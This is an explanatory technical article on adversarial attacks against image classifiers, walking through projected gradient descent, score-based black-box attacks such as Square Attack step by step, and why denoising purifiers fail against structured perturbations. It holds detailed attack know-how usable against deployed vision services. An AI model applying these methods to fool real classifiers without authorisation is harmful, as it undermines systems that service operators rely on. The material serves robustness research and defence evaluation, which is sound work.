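# Structured adversarial noise from score-based black-box attacks, and why denoising defences struggle against it

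## Attacks, purifiers and the argument about structure

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine", from a fixed list. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the picture, chosen to make the classifier mislabel it. In *NCIS*, Cha, Ko and colleagues (2021) attacked ResNet-152, a standard network. The attack reduced the share of test photographs it labelled correctly from 78.25% to 6.20%, without changing any colour value by more than about 6% of its range.

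Some defences, called purifiers, clean each picture before it reaches the classifier. They work well against some attacks and badly against others. One explanation is that their success depends on the pattern the attack leaves in the picture, which may be fine grain, like television static, or blocks of flat colour.

### Scores and budgets

A colour picture is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), each usually from 0 to 255. Researchers rescale this range to run from 0 to 1, so one level becomes a step of 1/255. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 such numbers. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) writes the classifier as a function $f$ that takes the list $x$ and returns $K$ scores, one per class. The predicted class is the one with the highest score.

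An adversarial example for a picture $x$ of true class $y$ is a second picture $\hat{x}$ that meets three conditions:

$$\arg\max_k f_k(\hat{x}) \neq y, \qquad \|\hat{x}-x\|_p \le \epsilon, \qquad \hat{x}\in[0,1]^d$$

The classifier mislabels $\hat{x}$, which is close to $x and is a valid image, meaning that all $d$ of its values are in the allowed range. The difference $\hat{x}-x$ is the perturbation, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong class and untargeted if any wrong class will do.

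The subscript $p$ specifies the measure of closeness. The L-infinity measure counts only the largest single change. A budget of 8/255 lets each colour value change by up to 8 of the 255 levels, so a red value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128, and all 150,528 values in a 224-by-224-pixel picture may change at once. The L2 measure is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an L2 budget limits the total change. Cha and colleagues use an L2 budget of 5 in some tests. Spread evenly over a picture of the same size, that budget changes every value by a little over 3 levels. An attacker could also use all of it to move 25 values from one end of the range to the other, leaving the rest unchanged.

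Neither budget limits how the changes to neighbouring pixels relate to each other. Raising every value in a patch by 8 levels uses exactly as much of either budget as alternately raising and lowering them by 8.

### Attacks that follow the gradient

The standard attack for someone who has the whole network in hand is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference point for the field. The attacker picks a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that grows as the network with parameters $\theta$ loses confidence in the right class $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for every colour value, the direction of change that raises the loss. PGD then repeats one step:

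$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

The sign function keeps only the sign of the gradient, so each value moves up or down by the same small amount $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ moves any value outside the allowed set $x+\mathcal{S}$ back to its edge. Cha and colleagues ran ten steps of 1.6/255 with a budget of 16/255, so a value whose gradient never changes sign reaches the limit on the last step. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

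PGD updates each pixel value using its own gradient, and nothing in the formula ties neighbouring pixels together, so the result is typically fine-grained noise.

### What the attacker can see

PGD needs the network's parameters, which owners of commercial services rarely release. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveys 164 attacks that don't need them and sorts the attacks by what the attacker gets back from the target.

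Some attackers get no output from the target model, so they run an attack such as PGD on a substitute and hope the perturbation also fools the target. Whether it does depends on how similar the two models are. Other attackers can submit images to the target but receive only the predicted label. Score-based attackers submit images and receive the scores or probabilities.

An attacker who sees scores can learn much more from a query than one who sees only labels. Suppose the target gives a photograph 0.62 for "cat" and 0.21 for "dog", then 0.57 and 0.25 after the attacker changes a few pixels. The label is "cat" both times, so an attacker who sees only labels learns very little. A score-based attacker sees that the margin between the top two classes has shrunk from 0.41 to 0.32, and knows that the change helped. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based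 Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* that score-based attacks typically need fewer queries than label-only attacks and succeed more often.

That advantage depends on how many scores the service returns. Google's Cloud Vision uses tens of thousands of labels, and the operator of a service that size has little reason to return a score for every label. When Suya and colleagues adapted a score-based attack to work with only the top score, a label-only attack outperformed it over most of the test.

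There are two main ways to use the scores. One is to estimate the gradient that the attacker cannot compute. Write $M(x)$ for the margin between the leading class and the runner-up. The attacker tries $m$ random directions $u_i$, takes a tiny step $\mu$ along each, and averages the directions, weighting each by how much the margin changed:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{M(x+\mu u_i)-M(x)}{\mu}\,u_i$$

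A step against $\hat{g}$ shrinks the margin, and from there the attack proceeds much like PGD, at a cost of many queries per step.

The other way is random search, which does not estimate a gradient. The attacker proposes a random change, keeps it if the margin falls, and discards it otherwise. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, class NES, Bandits and ZOsignSGD as gradient estimators, and SimBA and Square Attack as random search. The term "score-based" describes what the attacker sees, not what the perturbation looks like. In random search, the perturbation is built up from the accepted changes, so its appearance depends on the kind of change the attacker proposes. Square Attack, the best known of these methods, proposes squares of uniform colour.

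Researchers also run score-based attacks on models they could inspect fully, to check for gradient masking. Some defences make the gradients uninformative, so PGD fails even though adversarial examples exist. Score-based attacks don't use gradients, so they can still find those examples.

### Purifiers and their price

A purifier is a denoising step a defender applies to every input before classification to remove adversarial perturbations. It can be as simple as JPEG compression or a blur, or it can be a trained neural network. Definitions of success differ slightly. Cha and colleagues require an ideal purifier $T$ to make the classifier $g$ give the same answer for the attacked picture $x'$ as for the original $x$, so that $g(T(x')) = g(x)$. In *PurSAMERE*, Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026) require the purifier to recover the original picture, $T(x')\approx x$. The first condition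 is easier to meet, because a purified picture may look quite unlike the original and still be assigned the same class.

The defender does not know which inputs have been attacked, so the purifier also alters clean ones. Evaluations therefore report both clean accuracy, the share of inputs classified correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy, the share classified correctly under one. On ResNet-152, Cha and colleagues found that light JPEG compression left clean accuracy almost unchanged at 78.13% but gave practically no protection against PGD, with robust accuracy of 6.25%. Seven passes of a Gaussian blur raised robust accuracy to 44.92% but lowered clean accuracy to 63.32%.

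A heavier purifier can thus gain robustness by losing accuracy on clean inputs, and a comparison that ignores this loss can mislead. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) compare purifiers with simple transformations such as JPEG, requiring that the simple transformation lose no more clean accuracy than the purifier does.

### Attacking the classifier alone, or the purifier with it

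Measured robust accuracy also depends on which system the attack targets. In a purifier-blind attack, the attacker computes the perturbation against the classifier alone, and the perturbed input then passes through the purifier. In a whole-pipeline attack, the attacker queries the purifier and classifier together or computes gradients through both.

As a toy example, suppose a picture consists of two grey pixels side by side, with values $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the classifier answers "cat" whenever $3p_1 - p_2$ exceeds 0.95. The picture (0.5, 0.5) scores 1.0, so the classifier correctly answers "cat". The attacker can change each pixel by at most 8/255, or about 0.031. An attacker who considers only the classifier lowers $p_1$ and raises $p_2$ by the full amount, which reduces the score to 0.875 and makes the classifier's answer wrong.

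If a purifier in front of the classifier replaces both pixels with their average, which is still 0.5 after the attack, the score returns to 1.0 and the attack fails. But an attacker who studies the purifier and classifier together finds that their joint score is $p_1 + p_2$. This attacker lowers both pixels equally, the score falls to 0.937, and the attack succeeds. Averaging two equally darkened pixels leaves them unchanged, so the purifier doesn't remove the perturbation.

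Real purifiers show the same gap. Cha and colleagues tested their blur, their own neural purifier NCIS and the earlier neural purifier NRP on ImageNet photographs, with a budget of 16/255 and some random noise added to each input. Hoang and colleagues tested their purifier, PurSAMERE, on small CIFAR-10 pictures with a budget of 8/255. PurSAMERE searches within a set radius of the input for a picture that fits what a generative model has learned about ordinary images.

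| Purifier | Clean accuracy | Purifier-blind PGD | Whole-pipeline PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur (ImageNet) | 63.06% | 44.46% | 7.90% |
| NRP (ImageNet) | 66.56% | 37.30% | 33.52% |
| NCIS, five passes (ImageNet) | 61.20% | 48.42% | 33.20% |
| PurSAMERE, radius 2 (CIFAR-10) | 91.18% | 87.88% | 48.17% |
| PurSAMERE, radius 3 (CIFAR-10) | 85.68% | 84.17% | 69.08% |

Even the rankings change when the attacker includes the purifier in the attack. The blur beats NRP by seven points when the attacker ignores the purifier, but loses by more than twenty-five when the attacker includes it. Similarly, a radius of 2 is the better setting for PurSAMERE against the first attack but much worse against the second.

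Many purifiers have no convenient gradient, so the whole-pipeline attackers in both studies approximated one. In Hoang and colleagues' version, the attacker runs the real purifier to get its output, then computes the gradient as if the purifier had left the input unchanged. A better approximation might lower the figures in the last column further.

Cha and colleagues defend the purifier-blind setting as the realistic one. They give the example of a company that protects an image service with a purifier, and argue that an attacker who can get inside the purifier has already breached the whole service, so the classifier's robustness is a secondary concern. This argument fits gradient-based attacks best. A score-based attacker does not need a breach, because the scores returned by a service with a purifier inside it already reflect the purifier.

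Researchers still test purifiers both against attacks that ignore the purifier and against attacks that take it into account. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) generates its attacks on a bare ResNet-50 before applying the purifiers. It uses AutoAttack, a standard suite that combines gradient-based attacks with Square Attack. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), which introduced a purifier that adds Gaussian noise and removes it with a diffusion model, reports results for both settings, with much higher robust accuracy when the attacker ignores the purifier.

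### The argument from structure

A perturbation is structured if its value at one pixel can be predicted from nearby pixels, as in squares, stripes or smooth waves. In unstructured noise, neighbouring values are nearly independent and average out to about zero within a small patch.

1. Score-based random search yields structured perturbations.
2. Many purifiers assume unstructured noise.
3. A perturbation that breaks a purifier's assumption survives purification.
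4. So these purifiers do worse against such attacks.

Most of the argument comes from Cha and colleagues, who first measured PGD noise in half a million small patches and found that its mean within a patch was close to zero. This led them to the blur, which averages neighbouring pixels and which NCIS builds on. When they later tried Square Attack, their purifiers did less well than several simple image transformations. They saw what they called "structured noise" in the perturbations and wrote that they believed this was the reason.

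Other purifiers rely on a different regularity, which is how perturbations are distributed across frequencies. *MANI-Pure* (2025) builds on the finding that common attacks concentrate their perturbations in high frequencies (rapid changes from one pixel to the next), and its purifier targets those frequencies. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) finds that the damage from a perturbation tends to grow with frequency. Its purifier therefore copies low-frequency content from the attacked picture into the cleaned one, on the assumption that this content is nearly intact. It would also copy any perturbation that an attacker had put in the low frequencies.

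The two-pixel example illustrates the third step. Averaging removed the perturbation that raised one pixel and lowered the other, but left unchanged the one that shifted both pixels together.

The first step of the argument is about random search, but Cha and colleagues, who ran only Square Attack, state their limitation for score-based attacks in general. "Worse" in the fourth step could mean that a purifier has lower robust accuracy against Square Attack than against PGD, or that it does worse than other defences against the same attack. A purifier could do worse in one of these senses and not in the other. Cha and colleagues meant the comparison with other defences.

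## How random search builds a perturbation out of squares

Square Attack, the random search that led Cha and colleagues to suspect structured noise, has two versions that leave different patterns. Andriushchenko and colleagues designed one for the L-infinity budget and the other for the L2 budget.

### The L-infinity attack, step by step

The attacker tries to lower the margin loss, which is the score of the right class minus the score of the strongest wrong class. The loss turns negative when the classifier errs. The strongest wrong class can change during a run, so the attacker doesn't have to pick one in advance. According to *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026), this loss implicitly tracks the nearest decision boundary, and the search drifts if the attacker switches to cross-entropy, another common loss. For targeted attacks, though, Andriushchenko and colleagues use cross-entropy.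 They suspect that under the margin loss the highest-scoring class other than the target keeps changing, so successive changes to the image tend to cancel out.

A run goes like this:

1. The attacker covers the whole picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide. Within a stripe, each of the three colour channels shifts by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random, which gives eight possible tints. If the classifier already errs, the attack is over.
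2. The attacker takes a side length $h$ from a fixed schedule and picks a random position for a square of that size.
3. For each colour channel, the attacker flips a coin and adds either $+2\epsilon$ or $-2\epsilon$ to every value in the square.
4. The attacker clips the result back into the budget and the valid colour range.
5. The attacker queries the classifier and keeps the new picture if the loss is lower than the best so far. Otherwise the old picture stands.
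6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the classifier errs or the queries run out.

The jump of $2\epsilon$ in step 3 makes an accepted square uniform. With a budget of 8/255, a region whose original red value is 120 has red values of 112 or 128 after the stripes. If the coin comes up positive, the attacker adds 16 to all of them. The 112s become 128, and the 128s become 144, which clipping reduces to 128. Every red value in the square is then 8 levels above the original, whatever the previous perturbation was. The only exceptions are values near the ends of the colour range, such as a red value of 3, which can fall only to 0.

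When the run ends, each pixel keeps the shift from the last accepted square that covered it, or from its original stripe if no square did. In easy cases, most of the final pattern is stripes. With a budget of 0.05 (12.75/255), the median successful attack on the standard network ResNet-50 took 11 queries, one for the stripes and ten for squares. Each square covered at most 5% of the picture, so at least half the picture was still striped. On VGG-16-BN, an older network, the median was one query, so the stripes alone were usually enough. With a tighter budget of 4/255, the ResNet-50 median rose to 213 queries, so squares could replace much more of the striping.

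### How large the squares are

The attacker sets one parameter, $p$, the share of the picture that a square covers at the start. For a picture $w$ pixels wide and high, the side is

$$h = \sqrt{p \cdot w^2}$$

rounded to the nearest whole number. In a run of 10,000 steps, the attacker halves $p$ at steps 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000. For a shorter or longer run, these points move in proportion. Halving the area divides the side by about 1.4.

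With a 224-pixel picture, $p = 0.1$ and 300 queries, the schedule becomes:

| From query | Share of picture | Side in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 71 |
| 0.3 | 5% | 50 |
| 1.5 | 2.5% | 35 |
| 6 | 1.25% | 25 |
| 30 | 0.63% | 18 |
| 60 | 0.31% | 13 |
| 120 | 0.16% | 9 |
| 180 | 0.08% | 6 |
| 240 | 0.04% | 4 |

The first two halvings happen almost immediately, so the search tries the 71-pixel square at most once. The last 60% of the queries use squares of 9 pixels or less.

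The size of the squares therefore depends on how many queries the attacker planned for as well as how many the attack has used. At query 250, the squares are 4 pixels wide in a 300-query run but 25 pixels wide in a 10,000-query run with the same $p$. A purifier can therefore face very different textures in two evaluations that are both labelled "Square Attack".

The choice matters much less for the attacker. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried values of $p$ from 0.0125 to 0.4 on ResNet-50, and the attack always succeeded, in fewer than 140 queries on average. Wang (2022), in *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*, moved the halving points and got averages between 74 and 92 queries on the same network. Placing more squares per step raised the average from 78 queries with one square to 194 with sixteen. One likely reason is that the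 attacker must then accept or reject all sixteen together, even when some help and others harm the attack.

### The L2 version moves the perturbation around

An L2 budget limits the total change to the image, so once the attacker reaches that limit, adding a new square means reducing the perturbation elsewhere.

The attacker starts with a grid of five by five tiles. Each tile holds a pattern with two halves of opposite sign, and each half peaks at its centre and fades outwards without reaching zero. The attacker scales the whole grid to use the budget exactly. At each step, the attacker picks two random windows of the same size, erases the perturbation in the second, and spends what that frees on the first. The first window receives a mixture of its existing perturbation and a fresh two-peaked pattern, scaled in each colour channel $i$ to the norm

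$$r_i = \sqrt{a_i^2 + b_i^2 + \frac{u^2}{c}}$$

Here, if the two windows do not overlap, $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the norms of the existing perturbation in the first and second windows. The number of channels is $c$, and $u$ is any budget left over from earlier clipping. If $a_i$ is 1.0, $b_i$ is 1.5 and nothing is left over, the first window's new norm is $\sqrt{1 + 2.25}$, or about 1.8. The total norm before clipping is again exactly $\epsilon$. As before, the attacker keeps the result only if the loss falls.

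The L2 attack's finished perturbation has paired bright and dark bumps where the L-infinity attack's has flat patches. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose this shape because L2 perturbations found by other attacks tend to concentrate in a few places. The smoothness of the bumps mattered more than the number of peaks. On ResNet-50, giving each value in the pattern an independent random sign raised the average number of queries from 616 to 1,050, while using one peak instead of two raised it only to 650.

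### Why squares

The theoretical case for squares starts from how a convolutional network reads a picture. Its first layer slides small filters across the image. Each filter is a grid of $s \times s$ weights, and at every position the layer outputs the weighted sum of the values underneath. If a perturbation of size at most $\epsilon$ covers some of those values, the output can change by at most

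$$|\Delta z| \le \epsilon \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{covered}} |w_{i,j}|$$

The attacker does not know the filter's weights, but the filter's output can change most when the perturbation covers every pixel under the filter. An attacker who may change only $k$ pixels should therefore arrange them to contain as many complete filter positions as possible. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that the best arrangement is a square, or as close to one as $k$ allows. With 36 pixels and a 3-by-3 filter, a 6-by-6 square contains 16 positions, a 4-by-9 rectangle 14, a 3-by-12 rectangle 10, and a 2-by-18 strip none.

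This argument explains why the change should be compact, but not why it should be one colour. The limit doesn't depend on signs, and a uniform change reaches it only if all the filter's weights have the same sign. A filter that detects edges typically has weights that sum to zero, so it responds to a uniform square only along its border.

Andriushchenko and colleagues justify using a single colour with a heuristic argument instead. A network's gradient is often roughly constant over small regions, so the useful direction of change is usually the same for neighbouring pixels. Suppose the gradient equals 1 throughout a block of side $h$. A uniform update of size $2\epsilon$ then has an inner product of magnitude $2\epsilon h^2$ with the gradient. If every pixel gets its own random sign, most of the contributions cancel and the typical magnitude is about $2\epsilon h$. For a square 50 pixels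 wide, the uniform update's inner product is therefore about 50 times larger.

They then tested the design choices separately on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with ResNet-50 as the target, a budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries:

| Pixels changed in one step | Random signs | Starting pattern | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | One per value | Vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
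| Scattered | One per value | Random noise | 393 | 132 |
| Scattered | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | One per value | Vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Square | One for all channels | Vertical stripes | 129 | 18 |
| Rectangle | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per channel | Random noise | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per channel | Random squares | 90 | 20 |
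| Square | One per channel | Horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
| Square | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

Gathering the scattered pixels into a square cuts the average from 401 queries to 153. Giving each channel one sign within the square cuts it further, to 73. Using a single sign helps much less when the pixels are scattered (401 to 339), which fits the idea that neighbouring pixels need to change in the same direction. Keeping the pixels together matters more than making the region exactly square, since rectangles need only 20 more queries than squares. Ten runs of the final attack with different random seeds averaged 72 queries with a standard deviation of 2, so even the smaller gaps in the table are probably real.

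All ten variants succeeded on every photograph, including the one in the second row, which is random search with almost no structure. It changes scattered pixels with independent signs and starts from random noise. It took more than five times as many queries as the final attack. So random search does not produce structure automatically. The first premise of the argument from structure holds for Square Attack because its designers added the structure to reduce the number of queries.

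Squares also worked on three networks with a different kind of filter from the one in the convolution argument. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the attack on networks with dilated convolutions, whose filters read pixels with gaps between them. It succeeded every time, with an average of 48 to 86 queries depending on the network.

### A convergence proof for a different attack

Andriushchenko and colleagues also prove a convergence result for random search. Let $g$ be the loss as a function of the picture, with a constant $\beta$ limiting how fast its gradient can change. The random updates $\delta_t$ must average to zero and satisfy two conditions:

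$$\mathbb{E}\|\delta_t\|_2^2 \le \gamma_t^2 C, \qquad \mathbb{E}|\langle \delta_t, v\rangle| \ge \tilde{C}\gamma_t\|v\|_2 \ \text{ for every direction } v$$

The first keeps the updates from being too large. The second requires a typical update to have some component along every possible direction. With step sizes $\gamma_t = \gamma/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps, it follows that

$$\min_{t\le T}\ \mathbb{E}\|\nabla g(x_t)\|_2 \le \frac{2}{\gamma\tilde{C}\sqrt{T}}\left(g(x_0) - \mathbb{E}\,g(x_{T+1}) + \frac{\gamma^2 C\beta}{2}\right)$$

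The right-hand side shrinks as $T$ grows, so the search eventually reaches a point where the gradient is close to zero. That point may not be an adversarial example, because the loss can level off while the classifier's prediction is still correct. The theorem also leaves out the perturbation budget and the limits on colour values.

The final version of Square Attack violates the second condition. The counterexample is a checkerboard direction, with $+1$ and $-1$ on alternating pixels, which is the finest-grained pattern a picture can contain. A uniform 2-by-2 square always covers two of each, so its inner product with the checkerboard is zero. (The paper defines its pattern as $(-1)^{kl}$ for row $k$ and column $l$, which does not cancel this way; $(-1)^{k+l}$ does.) The same is true of any square with an even side, and in a square with an odd side all but one pixel cancels. The condition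 holds if each value gets its own random sign. The guarantee therefore covers the random-sign variant, which averaged 153 queries, but not the final version, which averaged 73.

### The shapes that other attacks impose

Other score-based attacks search with other shapes, and some impose no shape. NES (natural evolution strategies) is one of the gradient estimators that average random directions. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (Roith, Bungert and Wacker, 2025) describes a version in which each direction is Gaussian noise, independent for every colour value. With many samples and weak noise, the average points along the gradient. With 50 samples and 150,528 values to estimate, the average is mostly noise. NES perturbations therefore have little structure unless the attacker restricts the samples to low frequencies,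 and Cha and colleagues' general statement about score-based attacks does not fit the unrestricted version.

Bandits saves queries by assuming that the gradient changes little from one step to the next and is similar at neighbouring pixels. The second assumption lets the attacker divide the picture into fixed square tiles and estimate one value per tile.

Two other attacks also switch whole regions between $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$. The Parsimonious attack divides the image into a grid of equal squares, searches for the best combination of signs, then splits the squares into smaller ones and repeats. SignHunter does something similar with horizontal bands. Both leave blocks aligned to a grid, whereas Square Attack's blocks can land anywhere and overlap.

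*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) describes SimBA as drawing a random vector from an orthonormal basis, a set of mutually perpendicular directions, and adding it to the picture or subtracting it. Basis vectors that are single pixels leave isolated dots, while the cosine waves used in SimBA-DCT leave smooth ripples across the picture. Because the directions are perpendicular, no later step can undo an earlier bad one. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that SimBA's success rate stops rising once the perturbation has used up the budget.

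The table below compares L-infinity attacks on Inception v3, another standard network, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. The results are from 2020, except for the NES row, which comes from Wang's 2022 experiment with the same limits.

| Attack | Shape of the search | Failure rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Independent noise | 13.2% | 1,763 |
| Bandits | Fixed tiles | 3.4% | 957 |
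| Parsimonious | Grid of squares | 1.5% | 722 |
| SignHunter | Horizontal bands | 1.0% | 471 |
| Square Attack | Squares anywhere | 0.3% | 197 |

These attacks differ in more than shape. NES and Bandits use queries to estimate a gradient, while the other three switch directly between the extremes of the perturbation budget. The ResNet-50 test of individual design choices is better evidence that squares help, because it holds the rest of the attack fixed.

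The L2 averages are harder to compare because they count only successful attacks. On Inception v3, SimBA-DCT averaged 651 queries and Square Attack 1,100, but SimBA-DCT failed on 35.5% of the photographs and Square Attack on 7.1%. On the photographs where SimBA-DCT, Bandits and Square Attack all succeeded, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA-DCT 647. In targeted L2 attacks, however, Square Attack failed 33.5% of the time, more often than SimBA-DCT (25.5%) or Bandits (24.5%).

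### How the attack compares now

Square Attack is still a standard reference point. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which proposes a defence against score-based attacks, calls the attack very powerful and says it needs only a few dozen queries. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025) compared 29 attacks that query the target. Among the score-based attacks, Square Attack was the best of those that use random search, and SignHunter was the best of those that estimate gradients. MCG and PRGF performed best overall, but they also use a substitute model, which the attacker has to obtain or train.

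The figure of "a few dozen queries" applies to an undefended network and a generous budget. Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked pictures, makes the attack much less effective. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) allowed 1,000 queries and a budget of 4/255. Square Attack succeeded on 16.05% of photographs against an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and on 8.6% to 8.9% against four of the most robust networks available. These were the highest rates among the fourteen black-box attacks tested, and no other black-box attack exceeded 1.7% on those four networks. AutoAttack, which can also use gradients, succeeded on 26% to 28%.

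Two of the four networks were convolutional and two were transformers, a newer design, and Square Attack did about equally well on both kinds. *Back in Black*, a survey of black-box attacks by Kaleel Mahmood, Rigel Mahmood and colleagues (2021), describes squares as having a particularly strong effect on convolutional networks, but there is no sign of that here, at least among these heavily defended models. The transformers also begin by applying filters to small patches of the picture, so the convolution argument may partly apply to them too.

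Djilani and colleagues started with $p = 0.8$. On a 224-pixel image, the first square is then 200 pixels wide, and the last, after all eight halvings of $p$, is about 13 pixels wide. Their perturbations are therefore much coarser than those in the 300-query example, where most squares are smaller than 13 pixels.

Newer attacks still change a whole region at once but look for better regions. *Superpixel Attack* (Oe, Yamamura and colleagues, 2025) tested regions of many shapes on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 and found that the best were compact and nearly uniform in colour in the original picture. The attack therefore uses superpixels, groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, whose borders tend to follow the outlines of objects. The attacker starts with a perturbation of $+\epsilon$ everywhere, flips its sign in one superpixel and one colour channel at a time, and keeps each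 flip that helps. After trying every superpixel, the attacker divides the picture into about four times as many.

Superpixel Attack beat the best of four older attacks by an average of 2.1 percentage points on 19 ImageNet networks, with a budget of 4/255 and 1,000 queries. On an ordinary ResNet-50, its misclassification rate was 87.28%, against 84.64% for Square Attack and 72.04% for Parsimonious. These rates include photographs that the network already misclassified without an attack. Parsimonious, which uses a fixed grid, did better than Square Attack on most of the defended networks. It beat Square Attack on 16 of the 19 networks, though always by less than a percentage point.

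## What makes a perturbation structured

Square Attack's squares are visibly structured, unlike television static, but less obvious patterns need measurement. To check how well nearby pixels predict each other, researchers use the mean within a small patch, the correlation between neighbouring pixels, the total variation and the frequency spectrum.

Three toy perturbations show how these measures differ. Take a grey picture 240 pixels wide and high, and move every pixel up or down by exactly $\epsilon$:

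- **Static:** flip a coin for each pixel.
- **Stripes:** flip a coin for each one-pixel column, much as Square Attack does at the start of a run.
- **Tiles:** divide the picture into 144 squares, each 20 pixels wide, and flip a coin for each square.

All three have an L-infinity size of $\epsilon$ and an L2 size of $240\epsilon$, so neither budget tells them apart.

### Patches and neighbours

The patch mean is the average change within a small patch, here 4 by 4 pixels. In static, the 16 pixels have independent random signs that mostly cancel, so the typical patch mean (the root mean square) is $\epsilon/\sqrt{16}$, or $0.25\epsilon$. A patch of stripes crosses four columns, each with one random sign, so its typical mean is $\epsilon/\sqrt{4}$, or $0.5\epsilon$. A patch inside a tile has only one sign, so its mean is $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$.

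Noise can have this structure and still average to zero over the whole picture. If 72 tiles go up and 72 go down, the overall mean is zero, but every patch inside a tile has moved by the full $\epsilon$. "Zero-mean noise" therefore means little without a patch size, which is why Cha and colleagues measured PGD noise patch by patch.

For perturbations that take only the values $\pm\epsilon$, with both signs equally likely, the correlation between neighbours is

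$$\rho = \frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\,\text{average of } \delta_i\delta_j \text{ over adjacent pixels } i, j$$

The correlation between neighbouring pixels is 1 if they always match, −1 if they always differ and 0 if knowing one doesn't help predict the other. In stripes, it is 1 for pixels one above the other and 0 for pixels side by side. In tiles, each row has 239 pairs of neighbours, of which 228 lie within a tile and 11 straddle a border, so the correlation is 228/239, or about 0.95.

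Total variation is the sum of the absolute differences between adjacent pixels. Dividing it by the number of pairs gives the average difference. For $\pm\epsilon$ perturbations, this average equals $\epsilon(1-\rho)$, so it gives the same information as the correlation $\rho$. It adds information when values change gradually, as in the smooth bumps of the L2 attack.

### The frequency spectrum

The discrete cosine transform, or DCT, rewrites a row of $N$ pixel values $x_0, \dots, x_{N-1}$ as a sum of cosine waves. The amount of wave number $k$ is

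$$g_k = \lambda_k\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n\cos\frac{(2n+1)k\pi}{2N}, \qquad \lambda_0=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{N}},\quad \lambda_k=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{N}}\ \text{ for } k\ge 1$$

Wave 0 is constant, and higher numbers mean faster changes. The squares of the $g_k$ have the same sum as the squares of the pixel values, so the transform shows how a perturbation's energy (its squared L2 size) is divided among the frequencies. With four pixels, the row (1, 1, −1, −1) has 85% of its energy in wave 1 and 15% in wave 3, while the row (1, −1, 1, −1) has 15% in wave 1 and 85% in wave 3. For a picture, the transform runs along the rows and then down the columns, which gives one coefficient for each pair of horizontal and vertical frequencies. Some studies use the Fourier transform, which splits a picture into waves similarly.

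The last column of the table shows how much energy the toys have in the lowest quarter of frequencies in each direction, a region that contains 6.25% of the coefficients. The values are averages over the coin flips, for patches that lie inside a tile.

| | Typical patch mean | Correlation side by side | Correlation up and down | Average step | Low-frequency energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | $0.25\epsilon$ | 0 | 0 | $1.00\epsilon$ | 6% |
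| Stripes | $0.50\epsilon$ | 0 | 1 | $0.50\epsilon$ | 25% |
| Tiles | $1.00\epsilon$ | 0.95 | 0.95 | $0.05\epsilon$ | 93% |

Static has a flat spectrum: each coefficient gets the same share on average. Correlation between pixels, at any distance, makes the spectrum uneven.

Published figures for "high-frequency" content are hard to compare because each group uses a different cutoff. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) counts the highest 27 by 27 of the 32 by 32 frequencies in a small image, so white noise is 71% high-frequency by its measure. *TESSER* (2025) reports 45–47% for a gradient-based attack with a term that rewards smoothness, but it uses log magnitudes, which reduce the differences between frequencies.

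### Why gradients look like noise

A PGD perturbation gets its texture from the gradient, and part of that texture comes from how the network downsamples the image. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives a small example. A 2-by-2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 moves across a 16-by-16 image two pixels at a time, so each pixel is multiplied by exactly one weight. If the output is the sum of the filter's responses, the gradient at each pixel is that weight. The gradient is therefore the same 2-by-2 pattern repeated 64 times, whatever the image shows.

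Max-pooling, another way to shrink the picture, has a similar effect. It keeps only the largest value in each small window, so the gradient flows back only to that position. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) traced the gradient back through a ResNet-50 and found that its high-frequency content jumped at each max-pooling step. An untrained network showed a similar trend, so training is not the cause. Average-pooling, which spreads the gradient over the window, reduced the effect.

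The sign function in PGD can then remove the remaining smoothness. Suppose the gradient has a smooth component of 0.2 throughout a region, and pooling adds +1 and −1 at alternate pixels. The gradient then alternates between 1.2 and −0.8, with a mean of 0.2. After the sign function, it alternates between +1 and −1, with a mean of zero.

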